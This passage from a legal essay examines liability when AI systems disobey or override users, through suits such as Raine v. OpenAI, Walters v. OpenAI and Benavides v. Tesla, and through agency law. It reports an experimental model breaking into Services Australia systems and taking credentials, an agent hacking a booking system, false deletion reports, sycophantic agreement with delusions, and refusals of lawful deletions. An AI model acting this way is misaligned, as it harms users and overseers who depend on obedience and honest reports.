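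The Raines deny that this was a glitch. They say that ChatGPT at first refused outright to discuss self-harm, and that in May 2024, days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced the refusal with an instruction to give users a space to feel "heard and understood" and never to "change or quit the conversation". They allege that in February 2025 the company went further and removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content. OpenAI had also told the model not to encourage or enable self-harm, which the family says left it with contradictory instructions.

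The family argues that a safer design was feasible because OpenAI had previously used the refusal rule and the same product allegedly still blocked requests for copyrighted material. They add that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but nothing ended the conversations or notified his parents. They want the court to order fixed refusals, an automatic end to conversations about suicide methods, and reports to parents when a minor expresses suicidal thoughts.

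OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said in its answer that the chatbot had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. It also said that he had described suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used ChatGPT, and had told the chatbot that people around him ignored his cries for help. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, objected that OpenAI was even blaming Adam for breaking its terms of use by using the chatbot in the way the company had programmed it to act.

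The hundred referrals only partly answer the family's case. They are relevant to causation, and they show that the system did not simply encourage him. But the family complains that the conversation continued after each referral, and so many referrals in one account could equally suggest that OpenAI's software had detected the danger.

OpenAI's public statements suggest that the failure was instead an error, a departure from what the company intended. In August 2025 it said that it trains ChatGPT to direct people to crisis lines but that some safeguards might not work in longer conversations, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). The Raines call this explanation a distraction, though they also argue that consumers do not expect safety features to weaken in normal use. Their preference for alleging a deliberate choice makes legal sense, because a design claim has to challenge a decision,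 and *Benavides* shows that a claimant may gain little by calling a flaw in every copy a manufacturing defect.

After the Raines sued, OpenAI introduced parental controls that can alert a parent when a teenager may be in distress. California's rule in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) lets a plaintiff in a strict liability case use such later improvements as evidence. The Raines could therefore cite the alerts to show that such alerts were feasible, even though they dismiss the controls as superficial.

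Their demand for reports to parents could lead to many false alarms. The complaint says the moderation software is up to 99.8% accurate. OpenAI claimed more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025, according to a petition included with the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). If the software wrongly flagged 0.2% of them in a week, it would raise 1.4 million false alarms. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has estimated that about 1,500 people a week probably talk to ChatGPT about suicide and still die by suicide. That would mean more than 900 false alarms for each such death. The real ratio may be quite different, because accuracy is not the same as the false alarm rate. A message with a crisis hotline number does little harm if it reaches the wrong person, but a report to a parent can do a lot, for instance if the teenager had been writing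 about abuse at home. Hundreds of flags in one account would be a much better reason to act than a single flagged message.

The case has moved slowly. A February 2026 order grouped it with eleven other suits and paused all twelve until they had a trial judge. OpenAI supported the grouping, and the Raines opposed it. Mondaq noted early that year that the court had not resolved duty, defect or causation, and no published ruling appears to have resolved them since.

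### Agreement, obedience and drift

The alleged behaviour varies among the later suits, though lawyers often group them with *Raine*. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit that is close to a pure case of compliance. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive. ChatGPT could have refused or firmly referred her to her doctor, an obvious alternative that the claimants can describe in one sentence.

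In the suits over Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself, the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT agreed with his delusions. The executor of his mother's estate claims that it "eagerly accepted every seed" of his delusional thinking and built on it, according to Courthouse News, which quotes the complaint. The Daily Journal reports that the state case centres on the mother's death, while the federal case, brought by Soelberg's own estate, centres on his suicide. The safer design here would be a model that disagrees more, which is harder to specify than a refusal and much harder to test.

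The parents of Mathias Habib, who died at 15, describe a different problem. According to Tech Justice Law (2026), the organisation that brought their suit in October, the chatbot led him unprompted into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. If nobody asked for that, the fault resembles that of the drifting companion chatbot in Yao's example rather than excessive obedience.

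*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight suits that state attorneys general filed on 14 October. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making false claims about safety. They object both to models that flatter users and fail to discourage suicide and to agents that act deceptively or maliciously against the user's intention. A developer can reasonably address both objections by building a system that follows instructions about files but refuses instructions about self-harm, though OpenAI's lawyers may call the objections inconsistent. OpenAI's Model Spec already ranks instructions in roughly this way.

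A protective system can itself create liability. The claimant in Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) pleads "negligent undertaking" beside the usual product claims. Under that doctrine, someone who takes on the task of protecting another person may be liable for doing it carelessly, even if they had no duty to begin. A developer that advertises crisis detection might therefore be more exposed to liability when the detection fails than a rival that never offered it. Courts generally limit the doctrine to cases where the attempt increased the danger or the person relied on it. A parent who stopped checking a child's phone because the app promised alerts would be a good example of reliance.

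Refusal can also protect someone other than the user. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that in April a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account locked until a further hearing, because his former girlfriend said that he had used ChatGPT to harass her and that she was in danger. Few would call that order paternalistic, since it was meant to protect her rather than the user.

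### The case for an allowance, and the case against

Claimants are suing both when AI systems follow user instructions and when they override them. Developers therefore have some reason to want a legal rule that an override does not make a system defective if the system acted for the user's benefit and met certain conditions.

Supporters can argue that if the Raines win, a developer that can foresee serious injury to a user will have to act, and it seems unfair to hold the developer liable for the side effects of acting. CPR can break ribs, and many states have Good Samaritan laws that protect rescuers from claims of ordinary negligence. Those laws mostly cover unpaid helpers, though, and a company that sells intervention as a product feature looks more like an ambulance service than a passer-by.

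Product law usually gives users no claim over an unwanted override that does no harm, and developers then need no protection. This gap considerably weakens the case for an allowance. An allowance would matter only when the override had injured someone or damaged property, and in many of those cases the system will have misjudged what was good for the user. If the override prevented a greater harm than it caused, the ordinary design tests can already take that into account.

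A departure is easier to defend when the user consented to it in advance. A user who says in the afternoon, "hold anything I write to my boss after midnight," has authorised the delay, and an assistant that holds the midnight email is following the earlier instruction over the later one. The answer is less clear if the user says at midnight, "I know what I said, send it." American courts have been reluctant to make businesses enforce a customer's earlier resolution. In *Merrill v. Trump Indiana* (2003), a compulsive gambler had asked a casino to keep him out, returned, lost heavily and sued the casino for letting him play. The federal appeals court held that the casino had no duty under Indiana law to keep him out. But that case concerned a failure to enforce the earlier wish. A developer that does enforce it has a stronger argument, because the user agreed to the interference.

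The consent has to be specific. Mohr had consented to surgery, but not on the ear the surgeon operated on. A line in the terms of service allowing the system to "act in your best interests" would cover the angry email, the locked door and nearly everything else, so a court could learn very little from it about what the user accepted.

How easily the user can reverse the act also matters. A ten-minute delay with a cancel button leaves the decision with the user only if the user knows about it. The pilots of the 737 MAX had a way to stop the software, but the Lion Air crew had never heard of the system, and the Ethiopian crew could not control the plane by the method that remained after they stopped it. A developer that relies on reversibility should have to show that an ordinary user could have found and used the control in the time available.

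Developers also have a commercial interest in claiming to know best. An assistant might discourage a user from cancelling a subscription to its maker's service or moving to a rival, under the guise of protecting the user. The motive can be hard to detect because the same design can serve both the user and the developer. Some clinicians might prefer giving a distressed teenager a space to feel heard to a flat refusal, but the Raines allege that OpenAI adopted this approach to keep users engaged. A court considering an allowance would want to see the company's internal tests, especially whether it measured what happened to users or only how long they stayed.

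The hardest thing to prove is what the user really wanted. Suppose an assistant holds angry emails overnight, and 70% of users cancel them in the morning. The developer will say that users really wanted the delay. But some may have cancelled because that was the easy option, and the figure doesn't show whether a particular claimant belonged to the other 30%. Both sides also have reasons to misremember what the user wanted. A risk of physical injury is easier to judge, because nearly everyone wants to avoid injury and a doctor can testify about the risk.

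The law of restitution has a more modest test, under which a person who protects someone else's property without being asked can sometimes recover the cost, but only if it was reasonable to assume that the owner would want the help. A neighbour who patches a roof while the owner is abroad may recover the cost, but one who repaints the house after the owner has said no cannot. Most protective departures by AI systems resemble the repainting, because the user has just given a contrary instruction.

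On balance, the argument for a broad allowance is weak, because such a rule would excuse secret overrides, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic claims to want. A narrow rule is easier to defend. It might cover short, visible delays when there is a risk of serious harm, and interventions the user specifically agreed to beforehand.

### A suspicious transfer

Suppose a user tells an AI agent to send $9,000 to a landlord. Yesterday, an email from an unfamiliar address gave new bank details for the landlord. The agent suspects fraud, so it holds the payment for a day and tells the user why. The danger is specific and the money may be impossible to recover once sent, whereas the user can end the delay by calling the landlord.

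Banks have faced this problem for longer than AI developers, and by default they must follow the customer's instructions. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023), fraudsters had persuaded a customer to send £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. The UK Supreme Court held that the bank had no duty to refuse, because the customer had given a clear instruction and it was not the bank's place to second-guess her. Since October 2024, however, regulations have allowed a British bank with reasonable grounds to suspect fraud to hold a payment until the end of the fourth business day after receiving the order. The bank generally has to tell the customer, and it is liable for any interest or charges that the delay causes.

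A rule of FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, gives American brokers a similar permission. They may temporarily hold withdrawals when they reasonably believe someone is exploiting a customer who is 65 or older or who cannot protect their own interests. Both rules require grounds for suspicion and set a time limit. A similar permission for AI agents could use almost the same wording.

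Product liability would contribute little here because the loss is purely economic whether the agent obeys and a thief takes the $9,000 or the agent delays a genuine payment and the user loses the apartment. The user's rights would depend on contract and any applicable banking rules, so a developer could choose either design without much fear of a defect claim. The delay still seems the better design, provided that it ends. Fraudsters coach victims to confirm payments, so one confirmation may not mean much. But an agent that keeps refusing after the user has spoken to the landlord has taken control of the user's money.

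### Files the user wants gone

A user tells an assistant to permanently delete a folder of old letters. The assistant refuses because it estimates, perhaps correctly, that most people regret deleting such things. None of the arguments for an allowance helps much here, because nobody is in danger, the user never agreed to the restriction, and the system could have warned the user or offered to keep the folder in a recoverable bin for 30 days. The refusal would look even worse if the developer earned an extra storage fee from it.

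The user can delete the folder later, but the refusal can still cause harm if someone else can see the files in the meantime. Suppose the letters contain the new address of a woman who has left a violent partner, and he still has access to the shared account. If he finds the address and attacks her, her physical injury makes a design claim possible. She would have to prove that deletion would have kept the address from him. The developer would then have to defend a design that denied her control over the files because she might miss them. Even the 30-day bin would be dangerous for her, so the reasonable alternative probably needs to let users delete files at once after a plain warning.

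The assistant's answer would be different if the user were being sued and the letters were evidence. Refusing to delete them might then be justified, mostly for reasons unrelated to nostalgia, since deletion could expose the user to penalties and the other side also has an interest in the letters.

If an assistant openly refuses to delete the folder, the user can still delete it by other means. The user loses that chance if the assistant reports the folder as deleted and quietly keeps a copy. For the woman in hiding, a false report of the kind Shapira and colleagues found would be more dangerous than a refusal, because she would have no reason to look for the letters again.

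## Warnings, promises and the user's share of the fault

The woman in hiding could have checked the shared account if she had known that her assistant sometimes reports deletions it has not made. The law on warnings deals with dangers like this, which people can avoid if warned. A developer's statements to users also affect whether it has promised that the assistant will follow instructions, and how much of a loss a careless user bears.

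### The duty to warn

For a failure-to-warn claim under section 2(c) of the 1998 Restatement, the woman would have to show that the developer could foresee false reports of deletion, that a reasonable warning would have reduced the risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without one. She would also have to show that the missing warning caused her injury, but many courts would help her by presuming that people heed proper warnings. Foreseeability has been fairly easy to prove since Shapira and colleagues published their findings on such false reports.

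Whether a warning is adequate is harder to predict. FindLaw's *Legally Adequate Warning Labels* notes that there are no objective criteria, that courts usually leave the question to the jury, and that an inadequate warning is no better than none. Warnings cost so little to add that omitting one can easily look careless, yet too many confuse people or teach them to stop reading, as Open Casebook's *Products Liability* points out. Henderson and Twerski, the Restatement's lead drafters, later proposed that claimants should have to produce a "reasonable alternative warning", according to Jotwell. A claimant against an AI developer would be wise to draft one anyway, so that jurors can judge whether users would have read it.

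According to Reed Smith (1998), sellers must warn users, consumers and anyone else they should reasonably know could reduce a product's risks. They need not warn about dangers that are obvious or generally known, an exception that Ausness describes as covering hazards the average consumer should know about. Most people who use a chatbot now know that its answers can be wrong, so a developer may have no duty to warn them of that. Far fewer would guess that an agent told to arrange a meeting might agree to buy a sponsorship.

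A warning also does not excuse a developer from adopting a safer design. A comment in the 1965 Restatement said that a seller who gives a warning may assume that people will read and heed it, and manufacturers used the comment to defend dangerous designs. FindLaw's *New Warnings About Product Liability* reports that the drafters of the 1998 Restatement rejected that position and that courts soon followed them. In *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire v. Martinez* (1998), a mechanic had tried to fit a 16-inch tire to a 16.5-inch wheel, and the tire exploded. Its label warned against this and showed a worker being thrown into the air. The Supreme Court of Texas still upheld the finding of a design defect, because a safer tire design was available.

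A developer that could cheaply add an approval step before permanent deletion cannot just warn users instead that its agent may delete files permanently. Warnings matter most for failures that no developer yet knows how to prevent, and current AI systems have many such failures.

### What a warning about disobedience would contain

The usual notice, that AI can make mistakes, gives the user nothing to act on except a reason to check everything, which would defeat the purpose of using an agent. A useful warning would identify the instructions the system may override, how often it does so, what happens then, and how to stop it. For a file-management agent it might read: "This agent sometimes deletes files you have told it to keep. In our tests this happened in 1 of every 2,000 clean-up tasks. Deleted files cannot be recovered. To stop the agent, use the red button, because it may not respond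 at once to a typed command." (The figures are invented.)

Developers are most likely to leave out the frequency of failure, which may be the most useful part of a warning. At the same failure rate, a person who runs one clean-up a week would expect to lose files about once in 38 years and might reasonably do nothing, while a company that runs 500 a day would expect a loss every four days and would surely make backups. Publishing a rate has risks for the developer, though, since an update can change the rate and failures may be more common in real use than in tests.

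*Who is responsible when AI causes harm?*, a guide from the Canadian law firm Torys, also recommends identifying the inputs that may affect a system's performance. OpenAI has acknowledged that some of ChatGPT's safeguards may not work in longer conversations. Facts like this belong in a warning, because a parent could respond by limiting the length of a child's sessions.

The timing of a warning also matters. A warning in the terms of service reaches the user months before the danger arises, while a prompt such as "this will permanently delete 4,120 files" appears when the user can still prevent the harm.

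The four kinds of departure need different warnings. For errors and oversteps, the user mostly needs to know what to protect. An open refusal serves as its own warning, since the user can look for help elsewhere. But a system that quietly does half of what the user asked leaves the user wrongly believing that the task is complete. For protective departures, advance notice can let the user decide whether to accept them. A user who knows that an assistant holds late-night emails for a minute can switch the feature off. Such notices also lower consumers' expectations of a product, which is the effect that matters to Geistfeld's version of strict liability.

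### Walters v. OpenAI

The best-known ruling on AI disclaimers comes from a defamation suit that the radio host Mark Walters brought against OpenAI. In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, the editor of a website about guns, asked ChatGPT to summarise a different lawsuit, filed by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT accurately summarised the passages he pasted in. When he gave it a link, it replied that it could not read documents online, but after two more attempts it produced a summary in which the foundation accused Walters of embezzlement. The foundation's lawsuit contained no such accusation. Riehl found this out within about an hour and a half and never published the claim, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator isn't liable for embezzlement hallucinations that journalist didn't publish*.

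On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason of Gwinnett County, Georgia, ruled for OpenAI without a trial. She held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the summary as a statement of fact. AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) shows that she relied on both OpenAI's general disclaimers and ChatGPT's statements to Riehl that it could not open the link and that its knowledge ended in September 2021, long before the lawsuit began. She found no proof of negligence or actual malice (knowing that a statement is false, or recklessly ignoring whether it is), and Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual damages. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, thinks the case was so weak that it offers only limited lessons, but adds that if such disclaimers are enough to defeat liability, this type of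 lawsuit has no future.

A notice does little to help a developer whose agent has deleted a database, because it doesn't prevent the deletion. At most, it might have led the user to make a backup. A notice can do more in defamation, which depends on how a reader understands a statement, because making the reader doubt the statement can prevent the wrong itself.

Cason also rejected the argument that OpenAI was negligent simply because it released a system it knew would make mistakes, reasoning that accepting it would impose strict liability. That objection fails in a manufacturing defect claim, where the law does impose strict liability. Her reasoning applies best to ordinary failure-to-warn claims, where the specific messages in Riehl's chat are a better model for developers than the general disclaimer.

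In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), a Delaware judge has since declined to apply *Walters* at an early stage. Robert Starbuck, a political activist, alleges that Google's AI tools falsely accused him of sexual assault and other crimes. Google argued that its disclaimers meant no reasonable person could have relied on the statements. The judge refused to dismiss the suit in July 2026, because *Walters* was decided on evidence of what Riehl had actually seen, whereas nothing yet showed which disclaimer Google had displayed to whom, or how prominently. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, expects disclaimers to lose some of their force as people come to trust AI systems more. A product defendant would face much the same difficulty, because users will pay less attention to a notice of possible failures as the system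 becomes more reliable.

Starbuck also says that he had been complaining to Google since December 2023, well before the statements he is suing over. Those complaints help to show what Google knew, and in a product case, similar complaints could oblige a developer to warn its existing users.

### Dangers discovered after the sale

Section 10 of the 1998 Restatement makes a seller liable for harm to people or property caused by its failure to warn after the sale, if a reasonable seller would have given a warning. A reasonable seller would warn when it knows or should know of a substantial risk, it can identify people who are probably unaware of the risk, it can reach them with a warning they can act on, and the risk is serious enough to justify the effort of warning them.

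Manufacturers dislike this duty because it has no time limit. Ross (2003), in *Analyzing Manufacturers' Duties with Respect to Post-Sale Safety Improvements*, reports that Henderson and Twerski themselves called it a "monster duty". The duty also varies by state. New Jersey's product liability statute covers dangers that a seller discovers, or reasonably should discover, after the product leaves its control, according to Riker Danzig's *After The Sale*. Pennsylvania is less demanding. In *DeSantis v. Frick*, the maker of a refrigeration system sold in 1964 had allegedly failed to tell the owner about safety parts it was recommending decades later. The court, in an opinion by Judge Lally-Green, declined to impose a duty to tell past customers about safety improvements.

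Tracing the owners of a 1964 refrigeration system is difficult, but an AI developer can usually message every subscriber within minutes, which removes the main practical excuse for not warning them. Suppose a developer learns in March that the agent it has offered since January sometimes reports deletions that never happened. Repairing the fault overnight would protect future users, but the woman who thought she had deleted the February letters from the shared account would also need a warning, because she would not know they were still there.

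### The breach of the Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. One task was to find how much the Australian government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figures. According to OpenAI's statement, which Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, reproduces at length, it got into non-public parts of a statistics service run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's public health insurance scheme, Medicare. It ran commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files, overstepping its task while still trying to complete it.

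Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The breach happened on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, during a review of old training runs, but did not email Services Australia until 10 September, 83 days after the breach and 29 days after that record. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, and staff first saw it the following afternoon. In it, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, which its later statement contradicts. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that two other agencies did not hear until 18 and 24 September.

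The direct harm seems to have been small. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports that Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor" because the model had reached only aggregated statistics and no individual's medical data. He called the delay utterly unacceptable. OpenAI apologised for both the breach and its handling of the incident in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

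Section 10 would probably not have required an earlier warning, even if a similar breach had happened in the United States. The duty arises after a seller has sold or distributed a product, and OpenAI had done neither with this model. The section also covers only harm to people or property that the missing warning caused. A warning in August could not have prevented a breach in June, and the cost of investigating it is a purely financial loss. If a criminal had used the same weakness to damage the agency's systems in late August, the agency could have argued that the missing warning caused the damage, but ordinary negligence would be a more natural basis for the claim.

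The answer could be different if OpenAI had found the same behaviour in an agent it was already selling. Its customers would have been running software that might break into other people's computers, and they could have restricted the agent's internet access if they had known. Waiting 29 days to tell them would be hard to defend. The owners of the computers at risk are not customers, and a developer usually cannot identify them in advance, so it would mostly have to warn users.

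### When a description becomes a promise

Sellers may warn users that a system might disobey, but their marketing often implies that it won't. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, the sales law that nearly every state has enacted, a seller creates an express warranty by stating a fact or making a promise about goods that becomes part of the "basis of the bargain". The seller need not use the word "warranty" or intend to give one. Praise does not count, so "your trusted assistant" creates no warranty, but "always asks before it spends your money" is definite enough to enforce. It is uncertain whether these rules, like those on the Code's implied promises, cover an online subscription.

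Most of what the behaviour documents say would be a weak basis for a warranty claim. They describe what a model should do, and OpenAI has published test results showing that its models often fall short. They also say that the model will refuse some instructions, so nobody could reasonably read them as promising complete obedience. Courts disagree about whether a buyer must have known of a statement before it becomes part of the bargain, and few subscribers have read the Model Spec. A claimant would have a stronger case relying on a narrow, unqualified sentence, especially one that the developer repeated on its sales page.

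Ford's sales literature in about 1930 said that its windshields would not shatter even under the hardest impact. A pebble from a passing car broke Samuel Baxter's windshield, and the glass blinded him in one eye. He had bought the car from a dealer and had no contract with Ford, but in *Baxter v. Ford Motor Co.* (1932) the Supreme Court of Washington allowed his claim to proceed. Section 402B of the 1965 Restatement later adopted a similar rule. A seller who publicly misstates an important fact about a product is liable for physical harm to a consumer who justifiably relied on the statement, even if the seller was careful and had no contract with the consumer. An advertisement stating that a machine "stops the instant you say so" would be risky under this rule.

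Sellers can disclaim implied promises more easily than express ones. If a seller makes a definite promise and then disclaims all warranties, the Code disregards the disclaimer to the extent that it cannot reasonably be reconciled with the promise. But a clause stating that the written contract is the whole agreement may exclude promises in earlier advertisements. OpenAI, in terms quoted by AEI, tells users to evaluate output for accuracy. That is sensible advice for someone reading an answer on a screen, but it is not much use when an agent spends money before the user can check its work.

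A user who proves that the seller broke a promise may still recover very little. Suppose a company pays $240 a year for an agent advertised as never spending more than $500 without asking, and the agent buys $6,000 of advertising space. The basic measure of damages is the difference in value between what the seller promised and what it delivered, which can hardly exceed $240. The $6,000 is a consequential loss, which many software contracts exclude.

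### Misuse and comparative fault

Sellers often respond to a defect claim by blaming the user. If no reasonable seller would have foreseen the use, the claim may fail altogether. Foreseeable misuse, such as turning off an annoying safety prompt, usually affects only how much the claimant recovers. *Restatement Third, Torts* (1998) leaves the details to each state.

Most states use some form of comparative fault, under which a jury assigns each party a percentage of the fault and the court reduces the claimant's damages by the claimant's share. Under the pure form, a claimant who was 60% at fault recovers 40% of the loss. Under the more common modified form, a claimant whose share is about half or more recovers nothing.

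*Benavides v. Tesla*, the Autopilot case, shows how fault percentages work when the injured people did nothing wrong. In April 2019 the driver, George McGee, dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. His car hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%.

Michigan Public (2025) puts the total compensation at $129 million. Tesla's 33% share came to about $42.6 million, of which $19.5 million was for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The claimants could not collect McGee's share of about $86 million from Tesla, because he had already settled with them and Florida law does not generally make one wrongdoer pay another's share. The jury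 also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, which brought its total to nearly $243 million.

If McGee himself had been hurt and had sued, he could have claimed 33% of his loss under the rule that applied to a 2019 crash. In 2023 Florida changed its law to bar claimants who are more than 50% at fault, so a driver in his position today would get nothing.

Tesla argued that a pre-trial agreement limited punitive damages to three times its share of the compensation, which would have reduced the total to about $172 million. The claimants replied that the limit was a multiple of all the compensation, which would put the award well within it. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive award has no legal basis when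 the jury found the driver primarily responsible. The percentages alone do not support this conclusion, because they divide responsibility for the crash, whereas punitive damages depend on how badly Tesla itself behaved. U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), which lists the appeal as pending, shows that the Chamber's coalition also objects to any duty to adopt features that are not standard in the industry.

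The verdict suggests that a user's carelessness does not necessarily protect the developer from liability. Marquette University Law School described it as a sign that Tesla's strategy of blaming the driver may not work with juries. Electrek stressed that jurors could consider how Tesla had marketed Autopilot. Marketing that encourages people to trust a system makes it somewhat harder for the company to blame them for relying on it too much.

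### Broad permissions and ignored prompts

Suppose a user gives an agent full control of a house and ticks "don't ask again". Before leaving in January, the user tells the agent to keep the heating on. The agent turns it off to save energy, and the pipes burst, causing $8,000 of damage. A jury might put 25% of the fault on the user for ticking the box, leaving $6,000 to recover. If the agent had instead asked, "Frost is forecast and the pipes may burst. Turn off the heating?" and the user had confirmed without reading, the user's share might be 60%. The user could then recover $3,200 in a state with pure comparative fault and nothing in most other states.

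The wording of the prompt matters more than the fact that the user ignored it. A user who dismisses a clear warning about frozen pipes is careless, but most people would dismiss the fortieth request of the morning to run an unexplained command. A developer that designs prompts this way can foresee that they will.

A user may share the fault even when the system disobeyed a clear instruction. Suppose a user has read that an agent disobeys in 1 of every 2,000 tasks, and still relies on the words "don't touch the database" to protect the company's only copy of its records. That user has arguably been careless, because a backup or a restricted password would have protected the records whether or not the agent obeyed. An honest warning about disobedience therefore shifts some responsibility to users. That seems fair for a company with technical staff, but less so for someone who would not know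 how to restrict an agent's access.

Fault may also have to be divided among more than two parties. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes an Australian who asked an agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class. The article notes that responsibility for an agent's acts can fall on the model's developer, a cloud provider, the company that customised and deployed the agent, and the user who set the task. This user's share would depend heavily on whether he had asked the agent to watch for cancellations or to get him in by any means. The person who lost the place could not claim compensation under product liability, since missing a fitness class is neither an injury nor damage to property.

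## Treating the system as an agent: authority, obedience and loyalty

Heyneman and the person who lost a place in the fitness class have the same difficulty with product law, which is that nobody was hurt and nothing broke. In both cases an AI system acted for someone and did more than that person had asked. Agency law deals with this situation when the one acting is a broker, a lawyer or an employee. Its rules on departures from instructions are much older than software, and they cover financial losses as readily as physical ones. But the American definition of an agent excludes computer programs, so a court could apply these rules to an AI system only by analogy. (From here on, "agent" alone means an agent in this legal sense, and "AI agent" means the software.)

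### What an agent may do

Under section 1.01 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agency relationship exists when a principal shows that they want someone to act on their behalf and under their control, and that person agrees. The agent can then change the principal's legal position, for instance by signing a contract in the principal's name.

The agent's power depends mainly on actual authority. Under section 2.01, an agent has actual authority to take a step if, when taking it, the agent reasonably believes that the principal wants it, based on what the principal has communicated. An agent who knows that the principal would object lacks actual authority, even if the instruction literally allows the step. An agent whose belief is sincere but unreasonable also lacks actual authority.

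Under section 2.02, as quoted in Open Casebook, an agent's authority extends beyond the principal's explicit instructions to acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands those objectives. The casebook gives the example of someone asked to repair a car's brakes, who does not need permission to use a particular wrench but could not open a laboratory to develop new braking technology.

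Incidental authority can have serious consequences. In *Dye v. Tamko* (2018), roofers working for some homeowners ordered shingles and opened the packages, which had contract terms printed on the wrapping. According to the American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018), the question was whether those terms bound the homeowners. The court held that they did. If an AI system counted as a legal agent, a user who asked it to book a hotel would probably be bound too if it clicked "accept" on a strict cancellation policy.

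*Governing AI Agents* quotes the comments to section 2.02, under which an agent must infer "in a reasonable manner, what the principal desires to be done" and, in some circumstances, must ask. Summer Yue's deleted email illustrates this test. A human assistant asked to organise an inbox might reasonably archive old newsletters, but would check before deleting thousands of messages. The test depends on what a reasonable assistant would have understood, not on what Yue privately meant or on every possible meaning of "organise". None of the three product defect tests directly addresses this question.

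### Obedience, care and loyalty

Section 8.09 requires an agent to act only within actual authority and to comply with all lawful instructions from the principal. It makes no exception for instructions the agent thinks unwise. Section 3.10 lets either side end the agent's authority by telling the other, so an agent who objects can resign, although resigning may break a contract.

A human secretary given the angry email to send could therefore send it, ask whether the employer is sure, or quit. Secretly holding it until morning would be a breach, even if the motive were kind. OpenAI and Anthropic take almost the same position in their behaviour documents.

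Rule-based refusals are harder to assess, because developers forbid some lawful requests as well as unlawful ones. Refusing to help build a bomb breaches no duty, since section 8.09 covers only lawful instructions. But a human agent could not normally refuse a client's lawful instruction because some other company disapproved of it. A developer would answer that the user accepted these limits when signing up. That answer is fair if the user could have known about the limits, but weak if the developer added them later without notice.

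Under section 8.08, an agent must act with the care, competence and diligence that agents normally show in similar circumstances. This duty covers most errors. A bookkeeper who carelessly corrupts a client's accounts owes the client for the loss, even if it is purely financial. A bookkeeper who took proper care owes nothing, but the maker of a product with a manufacturing defect is liable however careful it was. A user with an injured hand would therefore usually prefer the product rule, while a user with a ruined spreadsheet would usually prefer the agency rule because it covers purely financial loss.

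Section 8.01 adds a duty to act loyally for the principal's benefit. Among other things, an agent may not compete with the principal, help the other side in the principal's transactions, or use the principal's confidential information for anyone else's purposes. *Governing AI Agents* describes AI agents that might break such rules by using private information to write personalised marketing or train new models. An assistant might also break them by talking its user out of cancelling a subscription to its maker's service. Product law would rarely cover this conduct, because the conduct seldom injures anyone.

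According to the same article, an agent must make reasonable efforts to tell the principal material facts. An agent that falsely reported that a file was gone would breach this duty as soon as it made the report, whether or not anyone later found the file.

The Restatement imposes duties of loyalty and obedience together, and an agent cannot use one to escape the other. This weakens the argument a developer might make that loyalty justifies protective departures because a loyal agent cares about the principal's good. Under section 8.06, a principal can consent to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal, but only if the agent discloses the material facts and the consent covers a specific act or a specified type of act. A user's request to hold any email they try to send their boss after midnight would meet this test, while a clause letting an assistant "act in your best interests" would not.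 Although the section concerns disloyalty rather than disobedience, a court could sensibly borrow its rule for advance consent to protective departures.

### When the principal cannot be reached

Agency law has long allowed some departures from instructions in an emergency. Section 47 of the Restatement (Second) of Agency, published in 1958, applies when something unforeseen happens, the agent's instructions do not provide for it, and the agent cannot practicably contact the principal. The agent may then do what they reasonably believe necessary to prevent substantial loss to the interests in their care. A comment in the 2006 Restatement, quoted in *Governing AI Agents*, applies a similar idea to an agent who has to appoint a helper in an emergency.

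Two English railway cases show the rule's limits. In *Great Northern Railway v. Swaffield* (1874), a horse arrived by train and nobody came to collect it. The railway put it in a stable, and the owner had to pay the bill. In *Springer v. Great Western Railway* (1921), bad weather and a strike delayed a load of tomatoes. The railway sold them locally before they could rot, without asking the owner, and had to pay damages because it could have contacted him first.

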